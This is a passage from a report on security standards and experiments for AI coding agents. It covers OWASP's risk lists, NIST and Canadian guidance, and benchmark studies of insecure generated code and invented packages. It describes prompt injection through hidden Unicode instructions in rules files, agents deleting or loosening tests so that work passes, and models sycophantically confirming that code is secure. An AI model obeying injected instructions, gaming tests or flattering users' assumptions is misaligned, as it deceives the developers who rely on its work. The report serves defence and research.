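OWASP also ranks AI risks in two lists, and describes both as awareness documents. It published the third version of the older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ranking, from first to tenth: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoned data and models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (numerical representations of text), and improper output handling.

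For this version, OWASP checked practitioners' opinions against incident data for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

Prompt injection ranks first in this list because of an expert vote. It would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, though there are good reasons to take it seriously. OWASP explains that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti, a vendor of security scanners, goes further and concludes that low counts mean defences are working. The data cannot establish this, because the count would also be low if victims did not notice the attacks. A vulnerability database records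 flaws in products, and an agent that obeyed a malicious comment in a company's private project would probably never appear in one.

Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has better support because both the vote and the incidents raised its rank. It means a model can take damaging actions in response to wrong, ambiguous or manipulated output, and OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. A review bot that can edit build scripts, holds deployment keys and merges without approval has all three. OWASP recommends giving the agent fewer, narrower tools and fewer permissions.

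In the list's announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the agent-security firm Zenity recommends containing "what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". The list gives similar advice, quoted by Invicti: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Limiting what an agent can reach is a sensible priority for coding agents, because no team can make a model reliably ignore instructions in the text it reads. A team can, for example, immediately withhold deployment keys from a review bot.

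Misinformation showed the opposite pattern to prompt injection, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it moved from ninth to seventh. The category matters for coding because an agent acts on its own mistakes. If it invents a package name, it may immediately install a package by that name, while a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Improper output handling, in last place, now covers output that a terminal or code editor interprets as control codes, so it is relevant to every tool that prints a model's text on a developer's screen.

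The second list is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025. It covers models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions, while the LLM list covers models as components of applications. Coding agents fall under both. The first four entries in the agentic list are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (OWASP, 2025). Two of its examples come from software development: the coding assistant Amazon Q under tool misuse and an exploit of GitHub's MCP server under supply chain.

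The supply-chain category also covers rules files. SC Media cites a demonstration in which Pillar Security researchers used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in these files. Coding assistants followed the instructions and added an external script to the files they generated, without mentioning it in their replies. Developers share rules files in online communities and project templates, so a poisoned file can spread much as a malicious package does. Signature and version checks would not have protected a developer who unknowingly chose a poisoned template.

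Neither list contains requirements that a tester can mark as pass or fail. "Agent goal hijack" names a risk, but a team must look elsewhere for a testable requirement such as "each tool runs in a sandbox". OWASP presents the AISVS as the source of those requirements. The LLM list makes it easier to get from a risk to a requirement, with an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including CWE.

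### Test guides, runtime controls and the cheat sheet

Auditors need procedures for checking requirements. The WSTG has none for coding tools, and OWASP's AI Testing Guide attempts to supply them for AI systems. Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* reports the release of version 1 and praises its methodology as practical and repeatable. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. Like the WSTG, it is a test guide. It can tell a tester how to check a requirement, but it does not set a level that a coding agent must reach.

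Despite its name, the Agent Control Standard has a different purpose. On 2 September 2026, OWASP announced that the standard's developers had donated it to OWASP's generative AI project. OWASP describes the donation as a step from guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that intervene while an agent is running. For example, a control could block a forbidden command when a coding agent tries to run it. This could help a team meet the AISVS requirements on authorisation, but an auditor would still have to check that the team had configured the control sensibly.

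A guide by the Open Source Security Foundation, OpenSSF (2025), covers the instructions that developers give their coding assistants. It includes sample instructions to avoid the OWASP Top 10 risks and follow the ASVS where it applies, which a project can quickly add to its rules file. The ASVS, normally a list for checking finished code, then becomes part of the model's input. This may well improve the code, but it is no evidence that the code complies, so a reviewer still has to check it.

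OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is the document closest to developers' daily work. It gives advice in "Do" and "Don't" lists, with no levels or pass criteria, but its coverage is much better than that of the formal standards. To guard against invented packages, OWASP recommends looking up every suggested name in the public registry before installation and distrusting packages that are less than 30 days old, have few downloads or come from a maintainer with no other packages. It also recommends automatically blocking packages below a minimum age and keeping an internal list of approved ones.

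The cheat sheet gives detail on tests that the SSDF and the AISVS lack. OWASP recommends that reviewers ask why an agent removed a test and whether it loosened what a test checks. For example, an agent might replace a check that a result is correct with a check that some result exists. On the news site, a test for the order of articles would then pass as long as the page listed any articles. OWASP also recommends automatic warnings when a pull request deletes tests or reduces the number of checks. It recommends that people write the tests for login, permissions, input validation and cryptography by hand.

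Several pieces of this advice would make good requirements with little rewriting. For example, "Verify that the build system flags deleted tests in pull requests from agents" is as easy to check as most ASVS requirements. Other advice is harder to convert. OWASP tells reviewers to examine every file in an agent's pull request individually, but an auditor can see only that someone clicked "approve", not whether that person read the files.

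The cheat sheet's advice on MCP overlaps with the AISVS. It recommends that teams keep a list of approved servers, record tool definitions and detect later changes, and watch for malicious servers that offer a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. OWASP's example for this advice, CVE-2026-39313, is less apt because it is an ordinary denial-of-service flaw that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, and has nothing to do with poisoned tool descriptions.

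For agents that pass work to each other, OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted input for the next and not letting a sub-agent inherit all the permissions of the agent that started it. Otherwise, malicious instructions in an issue comment can pass through the agent that reads it to a second agent, which has wider access and treats them as trusted input.

### Code and secrets sent to the model provider

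Coding tools that use a cloud model can expose sensitive data even without an attacker. To answer a request, the tool sends context to the provider's servers, often including open files, the project structure and terminal output. OWASP warns that this context may contain passwords, personal data or confidential business logic.

Developers often keep passwords in a file named `.env` and list it in `.gitignore` so that Git, the version-control program, never adds it to the shared repository. It is a common mistake to think this also hides the file from a coding tool, which reads the disk directly and may send the file to the provider. OWASP recommends adding such files to the tool's own exclusion list, storing secrets outside the project folder and inspecting outgoing traffic to see what the tool sends. For classified or highly sensitive projects, it suggests a self-hosted model. An exclusion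 list may not be enough for an agent that can run shell commands, because a command that prints the file puts its contents into the terminal output.

The draft appendix has testable requirements for protecting secrets, but the lowest level is weak. A company can meet AC.3.1 with written guidance that forbids secrets in prompts. This made sense when developers pasted text into a chat window, but an agent assembles its own context and can send the password file even when the developer follows the guidance. Automatic removal of sensitive material is required only from level 2, in AC.3.2.

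The April draft of the agent chapter has a better solution for credentials. Under 9.6.5 (level 2), an agent's secrets must stay out of everything the model can access. One way to do this is a credential proxy, a separate program between the agent and the service it uses. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. This also helps against theft, because an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal a key it never received.

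None of this keeps source code from the provider, because the model needs to see the code to change it. For confidential code, the practical choices are to self-host a model, send fewer files, or sign a contract that limits how long the provider keeps the data and what it may use the data for. AC.3.3 addresses retention at level 3, but a customer can do little to check what happens on the provider's servers.

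### What governments and standards institutes have published

NIST plans to produce a series of control overlays. Each overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can modify a control, add guidance or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for coding agents could apply the general rule of least privilege by specifying that an agent may not inherit the access of the developer using it. Organisations that already use SP 800-53 could then audit their agents with their existing procedures.

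NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 proposing control overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. The single-agent overlay fits coding agents best, since NIST defines these systems by their ability to plan and act with limited human supervision. The overlay for AI developers is less relevant than its name suggests because, like SP 800-218A, it is for people who build models. It would map NIST's control catalogue to SP 800-218A and a draft on misuse of foundation models.

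On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because a presidential order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. NIST had prepared that outline for a workshop in January. An auditor looking for NIST controls for a coding agent therefore had a use-case description and the general catalogue, but no overlay.

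*Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)*, dated 26 October 2026, is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance for anyone in an organisation who uses or oversees vibe coding. It defines the term as generating code from plain-language instructions, with the user still responsible for directing the work and validating the result. OWASP's entry X03 is about trusting the code inappropriately. A developer who carefully reviews every generated line is vibe coding by the Canadian definition but isn't doing what X03 warns against, so a company policy that uses the term should define it.

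The Centre's main principle is that oversight should match risk. A prototype that uses no sensitive data needs less review and testing than a login system or software for critical infrastructure. This principle works well for flaws in the product but less well for attacks on the development environment, where the danger depends on what the agent can access. If a laptop holds the news site's deployment keys, an agent building a throwaway dashboard on it endangers the site as much as any other agent on that laptop would.

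The guidance also has an unusually clear warning about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. If a developer asks a tool to confirm that a query is safe, the tool may do so because the developer seems to expect it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends asking neutral questions, without suggesting an answer, and warns against treating the model's agreement as proof of security. No requirement in the AISVS drafts covers how a developer phrases a review request, and it is hard to see how an auditor could check one, so measures like this will probably always remain advice.

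The formal international standards mostly cover AI systems in general. ISO/IEC 27090, which will provide guidance on security threats to these systems, entered the ballot on its final draft in March 2026, according to *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*. Because it is guidance, it would give auditors recommendations but no requirements to certify against. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in EN 304 223. Given that scope, the standard is relevant to the coding tool as a product but much less relevant to the code the tool writes.

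In the CWE catalogue, CWE-1427 covers failure to neutralise untrusted input in a prompt, and CWE-1426 covers failure to validate a generative model's output. Both apply to weaknesses in the coding agent, such as running a command from the model unchecked. An SQL injection that the agent leaves in the news site is still CWE-89, because the finished site contains no model. The two newer entries at least allow testers to record an injection flaw in a coding tool under the same label, which they will need to do to compare incidents in future.

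### Coverage of each class of vulnerability

The AI standards add the most on prompt injection and excessive permissions, because the AISVS contains checkable statements about both. They add the least on weakened tests, which only the cheat sheet addresses directly. The AISVS column below is based on the chapters of version 1.0 and, for details, the April draft. NIST's overlays have no column because none yet covers agents or coding assistants, and the Canadian guidance has none because it contains only advice.

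| Vulnerability | ASVS and draft SSDF | AISVS | Draft Appendix C | OWASP's LLM and agentic lists | OWASP's cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure generated code | Testable requirement (ASVS) | Absent; left to the ASVS | Testable requirement: human review and scanners | Advice only | Advice only |
| Invented or outdated packages | Known vulnerabilities testable; invented names absent | Absent; the supply-chain chapter concerns models | Absent, except as part of a threat model | Advice only | Advice only |
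| Injected instructions | Absent | Testable requirement, strongest for MCP tools | Absent | Advice only | Advice only |
| Excessive permissions | General least-privilege task (SSDF) | Testable requirement | Testable requirement | Advice only | Advice only |
| Weakened tests | Absent | Absent | Absent, except through general human review | Absent | Advice only |
| Leakage to model providers | Absent | Testable requirement for credentials (April draft) | Testable requirement, weak at level 1 | Advice only | Advice only |

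## Experiments on the security of LLM-generated code

Researchers measure the security of generated code by giving a model a programming task and checking the result for flaws. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) established this method in a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Failure rates in later experiments differ widely, even for the same model, because researchers choose different tasks and judge the code differently.

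### How such an experiment works

The task can be a single function, a file or a whole application. Researchers pick tasks where security matters, such as storing a password or accepting an uploaded file, so a failure rate of 40% does not mean that 40% of all generated code is insecure. The prompt normally describes only what the code should do, because many developers ask for code this way and researchers want to know whether a model adds protections without being asked.

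Suppose the news site needs a function that returns the picture for an article. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven coding tools a task like this. Reduced to its essentials, Google Gemini's answer was:

```
name = request.args.get('name')
return send_file(f"images/{name}")
```

Code vulnerable to path traversal can pass a functional test. The test requests `harbour.jpg` and receives the picture, but an attacker can request `../../etc/passwd` instead. Each `../` moves up one folder, so the server returns a system file from outside the picture folder. The code generated by IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory('images', name)`, which blocks such requests and serves pictures in the same way.

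Morkonda and colleagues collected 567 Python snippets generated by seven tools and searched them for 12 types of weakness, six with the scanner CodeQL and six by asking GPT-4o. They counted 995 vulnerabilities. At least one appeared in 73% of the snippets from Amazon CodeWhisperer and in 85% to 90% of those from the other six tools. The paper is from May 2026, but the tools are from about 2024 (they include GPT-4o and Claude 3), so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

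The total of 995 findings should also be interpreted with caution. GPT-4o assessed its own code as well as the other models' code. More than a quarter of the findings concern one setting, debug mode in the web framework Flask, which can let a visitor run code on the server if the developer leaves it on. Morkonda and colleagues rated severity by type of weakness, so a "critical" finding belongs to a type that is usually serious, but the particular line of code may be less so.

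Newer experiments run the code and attack it. As with any dynamic test, code that withstands the attack may still be insecure. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, wrote variants of their attacks for 40 tasks and broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original attacks. The rates of secure code found in such experiments are therefore upper limits. Scanners need fewer resources, but they miss more vulnerabilities and flag more secure code by mistake.

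The experiment must also check that the code works, because a program that does nothing can be secure. Yu and colleagues wrote a version of every task that refuses all requests, and strengthened their functional tests until each of these versions failed. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, checked their security tests in a similar way. They pasted the text of the correct repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and dropped any task whose security test then passed. Some of the tests they had inherited from an earlier collection wrongly passed this code.

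### Whether newer models write safer code

The security vendor Veracode has tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks. In 2025 it found vulnerabilities in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The latest update, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published on 28 July, reports an average pass rate of 56%, or a failure rate of 44%. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, and the worst of the 11 new models passed half. Veracode tested the models without agent tools and did not ask them to write secure code.

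Veracode sells products for finding and repairing such flaws and recommends them in the same announcement, which is a reason to look closely at the average. It combines very different results. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection and 87% of those for cryptographic algorithms. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's input runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection, where a line break in the input lets an attacker forge entries in the application's log. The tests cover only these four categories, so the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

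The report's averages are also hard to reconcile. Veracode gives 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, both below the overall 56%. The figures presumably cover different sets of models or rounds of testing. Small differences between them are a poor basis for a purchasing decision.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after comparing three successive versions in each of seven model families. They ran 32 models on 119 small tasks in five programming languages and collected 100 answers per task from each model, 380,800 programs in all. Each task had one test that checked whether the program worked and another that attacked it. In every family, the newest flagship produced code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did.

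The newest flagship in every model family tested still wrote working but insecure code on a first attempt, in 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. Google's share has barely changed since 2024, although its models now write secure code much more often. This is because the measure counts insecure code only if it works, and the share of the models' code that works rose from 69% to 94% over the same period.

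The results from Veracode and Santos de Moura and colleagues are compatible. Models handle two of Veracode's four categories badly, and for log injection, Santos de Moura and colleagues found failure rates near the maximum in every version of every model family. An average that gives such categories a lot of weight will change slowly even if models improve elsewhere. However, the 119 tasks were public before most of the models came out, so models may have seen them in training, which could explain some of the improvement.

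A new version of a model can also be more prone to a particular weakness. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors on a text-search task. The older models' code used a plain search, but the new models' code interprets the user's search term as a pattern (a regular expression), so an attacker can submit one that keeps the server busy indefinitely. This finding supports the requirement in OWASP's draft appendix on AI-assisted coding that teams reassess a coding tool after a major version change.

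### Real projects and working attacks

Small, self-contained tasks leave out most of what a coding agent does. Wu and colleagues started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects, 115 of them public CVEs and 35 from companies' own Java code. They turned each into three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the source code. The agents received a description of what the software should do, with no mention of security, and could build and test their work. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether attacks on it succeeded.

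Six agents attempted all 450 tasks, and five of them produced working code on about 90% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 was the strongest on security, producing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks. The other agents did so on between 16.4% and 24.7%. No agent produced code that was both working and secure on 252 of the tasks.

LLM-generated code can look convincing and still be insecure. In one task, the agent Kimi K3 had to write a Java class that imports uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. It read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because Kimi K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program creates objects from. Claude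 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests. Kimi K3's own checks were evidence that the import worked, but a reviewer could easily have mistaken them for evidence that it was secure.

Wu and colleagues include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own model, Qwen3.8-Max, helped to write the tests and was also evaluated on them. It ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The choice of tasks matters more, because Wu and colleagues ranked the candidate CVEs by difficulty and selected the hardest in each language. The 25% score therefore reflects performance on hard tasks.

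Results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this choice can matter. On the small tasks of Santos de Moura and colleagues, 13% of its answers worked but were insecure, compared with about 64% on the tasks of Wu and colleagues. A vendor asked for the model's vulnerability rate could truthfully give either number.

Yu and colleagues obtained similarly low scores from 145 tasks based on CVEs in 51 projects. When six models saw only the file they had to complete, 12.6% of their answers worked and were secure, 44.3% worked but were vulnerable to the attack, and the rest did not work. The models, which included GPT-5.4, were somewhat older than those Wu and colleagues tested, and they could not run anything before answering. Agents that could explore the whole project wrote more working code, but the share of secure code hardly changed.

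### Agents copy existing flaws

Coding agents learn a project's conventions by reading its code, some of which is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested how such code affects agents by giving them identical tasks in two versions of the same project. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project contained a protection such as a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory meant for it. In the other version, that code lacked the protection.

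The experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five C and C++ projects, and each agent attempted each version five times. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The difference averaged 35.4 percentage points across five agents and was at least 25 for every agent. There were few tasks, and the project only had to compile for the code to count as working, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

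The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a new web application next to existing ones that they did not need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure existing applications raised it by 4.4.

The C and C++ experiment includes the most recent models with published results here, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Sun and colleagues describe as recently released in their November paper. The evidence on whole web applications and on a wide range of weaknesses extends only to slightly older models, such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

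Leaving a known flaw in place is riskier when an agent might copy it. A team may reasonably decide that a missing check is harmless in an internal tool and leave it unrepaired despite the scanner's warning. If an agent later uses that tool as a model for a public page, the same omission becomes dangerous. Testing the public page against the ASVS would catch the new flaw, but the general standards include no guidance on considering what an agent might copy when deciding which flaws to leave unrepaired.

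### Weaknesses that recur

Agents handle some weaknesses much better than others. The table gives the results of Wu and colleagues for all six agents together.

| Weakness | Vulnerabilities tested | Working and secure code | Protection the code needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | Checks before the program reads or writes memory |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% | File names that cannot leave the intended folder |
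| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | Separation of input from commands |
| Deserialisation | 7 | 19.0% | Limits on the objects that incoming data can create |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | A check that this user may do this |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% | Rejection of values the application should not accept |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | Limits on the addresses the server may contact |
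| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | A decision about what each user may see |

Some of these groups are small, so their exact order is uncertain, but the general pattern makes sense. A programmer can see from the code itself that a memory access needs a check, whereas the code doesn't show which fields of a customer record a support worker may see unless somebody has written that rule down where the agent will find it.

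Missing authorisation in the medical records system OpenEMR once let any logged-in user amend a patient's record (CVE-2022-2732). The faulty page did not check for the necessary permission, although another page, which displays patient details, did. Yu and colleagues had six models rewrite the faulty page. When the models were not shown the other page, none of their 18 attempts was secure. When they were given general security advice drawn from vulnerability databases, one of 18 was secure. Some of those attempts checked only that the user had logged in, and others demanded administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians. When the models were shown the relevant code, 12 of 18 attempts were secure, and four others checked the permission only after changing the record.

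Across all their access-control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that 2% of the generated code was secure when models were given only the file in question, and 17.6% when they were also given the code that contained the access rule. Missing information therefore explains part of the failure, but most attempts failed even with that information. Testers therefore have reason to try a generated page with the wrong user's account, even if the page already refuses visitors who have not logged in.

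Unsafe defaults are easier to fix because the library can be changed. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that on tasks that turn incoming data into objects, 80% of working Python answers were insecure, mostly because the models reused an unsafe YAML loader that the prompt had imported. No working JavaScript answers were insecure on these tasks, because the usual loader is safe by default. On tasks involving signed login tokens, 73% of working Go answers accepted signatures made with the wrong algorithm, compared with 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name the algorithm. The models used the simplest approach that worked, so safe defaults protected even developers who hadn't considered the problem.

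In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had each of five AI coding assistants build a login system with hand-written SQL from four different prompts. All 20 applications used parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection, as ASVS requirement 1.2.4 specifies. They were much weaker on protections that involve the whole application, such as limits on password guessing and defences against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser submit a request.

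### What security prompts and feedback change

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their experiment with four agents and added one sentence requesting an implementation that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16 to 17 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, with little effect on whether the code worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one point.

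Yu and colleagues also tried a general reminder, but the average gain was only 1.3 points, and a few answers became too strict and rejected legitimate input. The experiments differ in models, tasks and wording, so nobody can attribute the gap to one cause. A likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' agents could explore the project and test their work, while Yu and colleagues' models were given one file. In 107 of the 145 tasks, the security rule could not be worked out from that file and the task description alone, and a general reminder does not supply the missing rule.

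A one-sentence security reminder is worth adding to a rules file because it takes almost no effort, but it does not justify skipping tests. Even with the reminder, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts failed, and information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest-scoring vulnerability categories for every agent.

Singh and colleagues tested adding guidelines from a standard to the prompt. Their first prompt asked for a login system, and their second for a "secure" one. The third added a summary of NIST's guidelines on passwords and logins, SP 800-63B. For the fourth, they returned the code to the assistant with the same summary, had it list which points the code met, partly met or missed, and then told it to fill the gaps.

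The results for account lockout, which stops an attacker from guessing passwords endlessly, show the progression. None of the five assistants included it after the basic prompt, one did when asked for a secure system, four did when given the guidelines, and all five had it after the review. Google Antigravity and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 still lacked protection against cross-site request forgery at the end.

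Singh and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that repeated prompting is "strictly required" for a comprehensive design. They generated only 20 applications, all with the same purpose, and much of their scoring sheet came from the guidelines they had put into the prompt. An assistant could therefore score well by following those guidelines without being any better at noticing what they omit. Still, the experiment supports OpenSSF's advice to put security requirements into a coding tool's instructions, and specific requirements worked better than the word "secure".

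Asking an agent to review its own code can also help. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check implementations that contained a copied flaw, the agents identified it in 69.9% of cases, although they had written it minutes earlier without objecting. However, the study tested this only on code known to be vulnerable, so the figure does not show how many false alarms a team would face.

In the web application tasks, warning agents against copying bugs from existing code removed the effect of insecure neighbouring code for Claude Opus 5 and reduced it for GLM 5.3, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style made the effect stronger. Many teams put that instruction in their rules files and may want to limit it to formatting and structure.

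Repairing vulnerabilities is less reliable than detecting them. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three models how confident they were that their code was secure, and used the answers to decide which programs to send back for repair. The models often reported high confidence in vulnerable code, and the repairs brought limited gains and often broke code that had worked. The models rarely fixed flaws that required replacing one library function with another. Two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

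*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which models that were good at following instructions repaired code better when given an explanation of a scanner's finding than when given the raw error message. A team that already runs a scanner could start providing such explanations immediately, provided it rescans the code and repeats the functional tests after each repair.

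### The missing comparison with people

These experiments show that models write insecure code, but not that they write more of it than people do. The tasks based on CVEs are unsuitable for that comparison because researchers chose them for a vulnerability that people had already shipped. For a fair comparison, researchers would give the same new tasks to models and to developers with similar time and tools, then judge the code without knowing who wrote it.

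The existing direct comparisons are small, old or contradictory. Morkonda and colleagues summarise three: Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference on tasks in C, and Asare and colleagues found that LLMs performed much like human developers. Livshits reports that Chong and colleagues found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's C solutions to programming puzzles than in human ones, and 7.1% more in its implementations of algorithms. Puzzle solutions are not very representative of professional software, and none of these comparisons includes a current agent.

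The OWASP Top 10 team can therefore still reasonably say that it lacks data showing generated code to be significantly riskier. But the experiments give developers good reason to test generated code at least as thoroughly as any other code, even if they don't know how people would have scored.

The experiments also leave out much of what happens in a real team. Wu and colleagues accepted each agent's first submission and disabled the features that let it ask a person questions. A developer might have mentioned that only editors may delete articles, and a reviewer might have spotted the missing check. But the reviewer might instead have seen 33 passing tests and approved the change. Studies of published code and of real conversations with coding tools can better show which flaws get through.

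Another problem with tasks based on public CVEs is that models may remember the vulnerable code. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The models' results could therefore be worse than they would be on a company's unpublished software. Only 17.8% of attempts at the 35 Java vulnerabilities from company code produced code that worked and was secure, which does not suggest a large effect, but these tasks also include more of the weaknesses that agents handle badly.

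### Invented and outdated packages

None of the attacks in these benchmarks would reveal a package that the model invented. Wu and colleagues installed each project's dependencies in advance and cut the agents off from the internet, which kept them from looking up the answers but also from installing anything. Other researchers have measured invented packages.

An LLM generates a package name like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Package names follow strong patterns, so if a developer of the news site asks for a Flask package that sorts articles, a name like `flask-article-sorter` is a plausible continuation even if nobody has published it. The model does not check the registry unless it has a tool to do so.

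If an LLM recommends a package that doesn't exist and nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the mistake does little harm. An agent will read the error message and try something else. The mistake becomes dangerous when an attacker registers the name, because the installation then succeeds and no error exposes it. The attacker's package can even do what the developer wanted, so that the tests pass.

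When a model repeatedly suggests the same nonexistent packages, an attacker can ask it common programming questions, check which of the suggested packages do not exist, and register those names. If the model suggested different names each time, the attacker would have to register an enormous number of packages to have a chance of matching one.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often LLMs name packages that do not exist when they generate code. The study used 16 models to generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages they named against the public registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

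They also repeated prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker therefore cannot exploit every invented name, but can find many that recur consistently by repeating prompts a few times.

The models in that study are from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates of 5.2% and 21.7% may not hold for current models. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests that today's models invent them less often. Neither study covers the models of 2026, or agents that look up a package before installing it. Even a low rate could matter to an attacker, who needs only one invented name that a popular model repeats to many developers.

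The percentages also count suggested package names, not attacks. A developer is at risk only if someone has registered the invented name with malicious code and the developer or an agent then installs the package. OWASP's advice to look up each suggested package and distrust new ones addresses the installation step, and it works regardless of how often a model invents names.

Outdated packages have a simpler cause. Models tend to recommend the versions that were common in their training data. Livshits cites work by Kharma and colleagues in which models frequently used outdated or insecure practices. That finding covers coding practices more broadly and does not measure how often models recommend vulnerable package versions.

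A dependency scanner can catch these versions, and an agent with access to the registry can look up the current release. But an agent that always installs the newest release will sometimes pick one that is only a few hours old, against Janca's advice to wait seven days. A team can avoid both problems by having the agent choose the newest version that is at least seven days old and has no known vulnerability, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

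## Whether the tests that standards call for find the flaws

The general standards call for code review, scanning and tests of the running application, and all of these work on generated code in principle. But each method detects only some kinds of flaw, so a clean result is weak evidence that the code is free of the others. Several researchers have applied different methods to the same generated code to see how much each one misses.

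### Static, dynamic and manual testing compared

For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 75 web application back ends (the server-side code). The tasks covered login, role-based permissions, file uploads, payments and webhooks (messages that one service automatically sends to another). Newer models have replaced all three, but the differences between the test methods matter more here than the models' failure rates.

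The static scanners Bandit and Semgrep raised at least one alert on 61 of the 75 back ends. Khan checked the alerts by hand, rejected 34% of them as false and kept 107. About two-thirds of those were passwords or keys written into the code, or servers that accepted connections on every network interface.

The dynamic test used a tool called Schemathesis, which generated valid and malformed requests from each back end's description of its own interface. This produced 161 findings, including 70 server crashes. The payment back ends accounted for 41 of the 86 high-severity dynamic findings but only 11 of the 107 static ones. One payment back end, generated by DeepSeek, accepted an amount too large for the database and crashed when trying to save it. Other dynamic findings, such as a server rejecting a request that its own description allowed, are weak evidence of insecurity.

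The dynamic test also hardly reached the pages behind a login. In the permissions task, only an administrator could create accounts, so the scanner had no way to log in. Khan managed logged-in scans of just 13 back ends, all from the login task.

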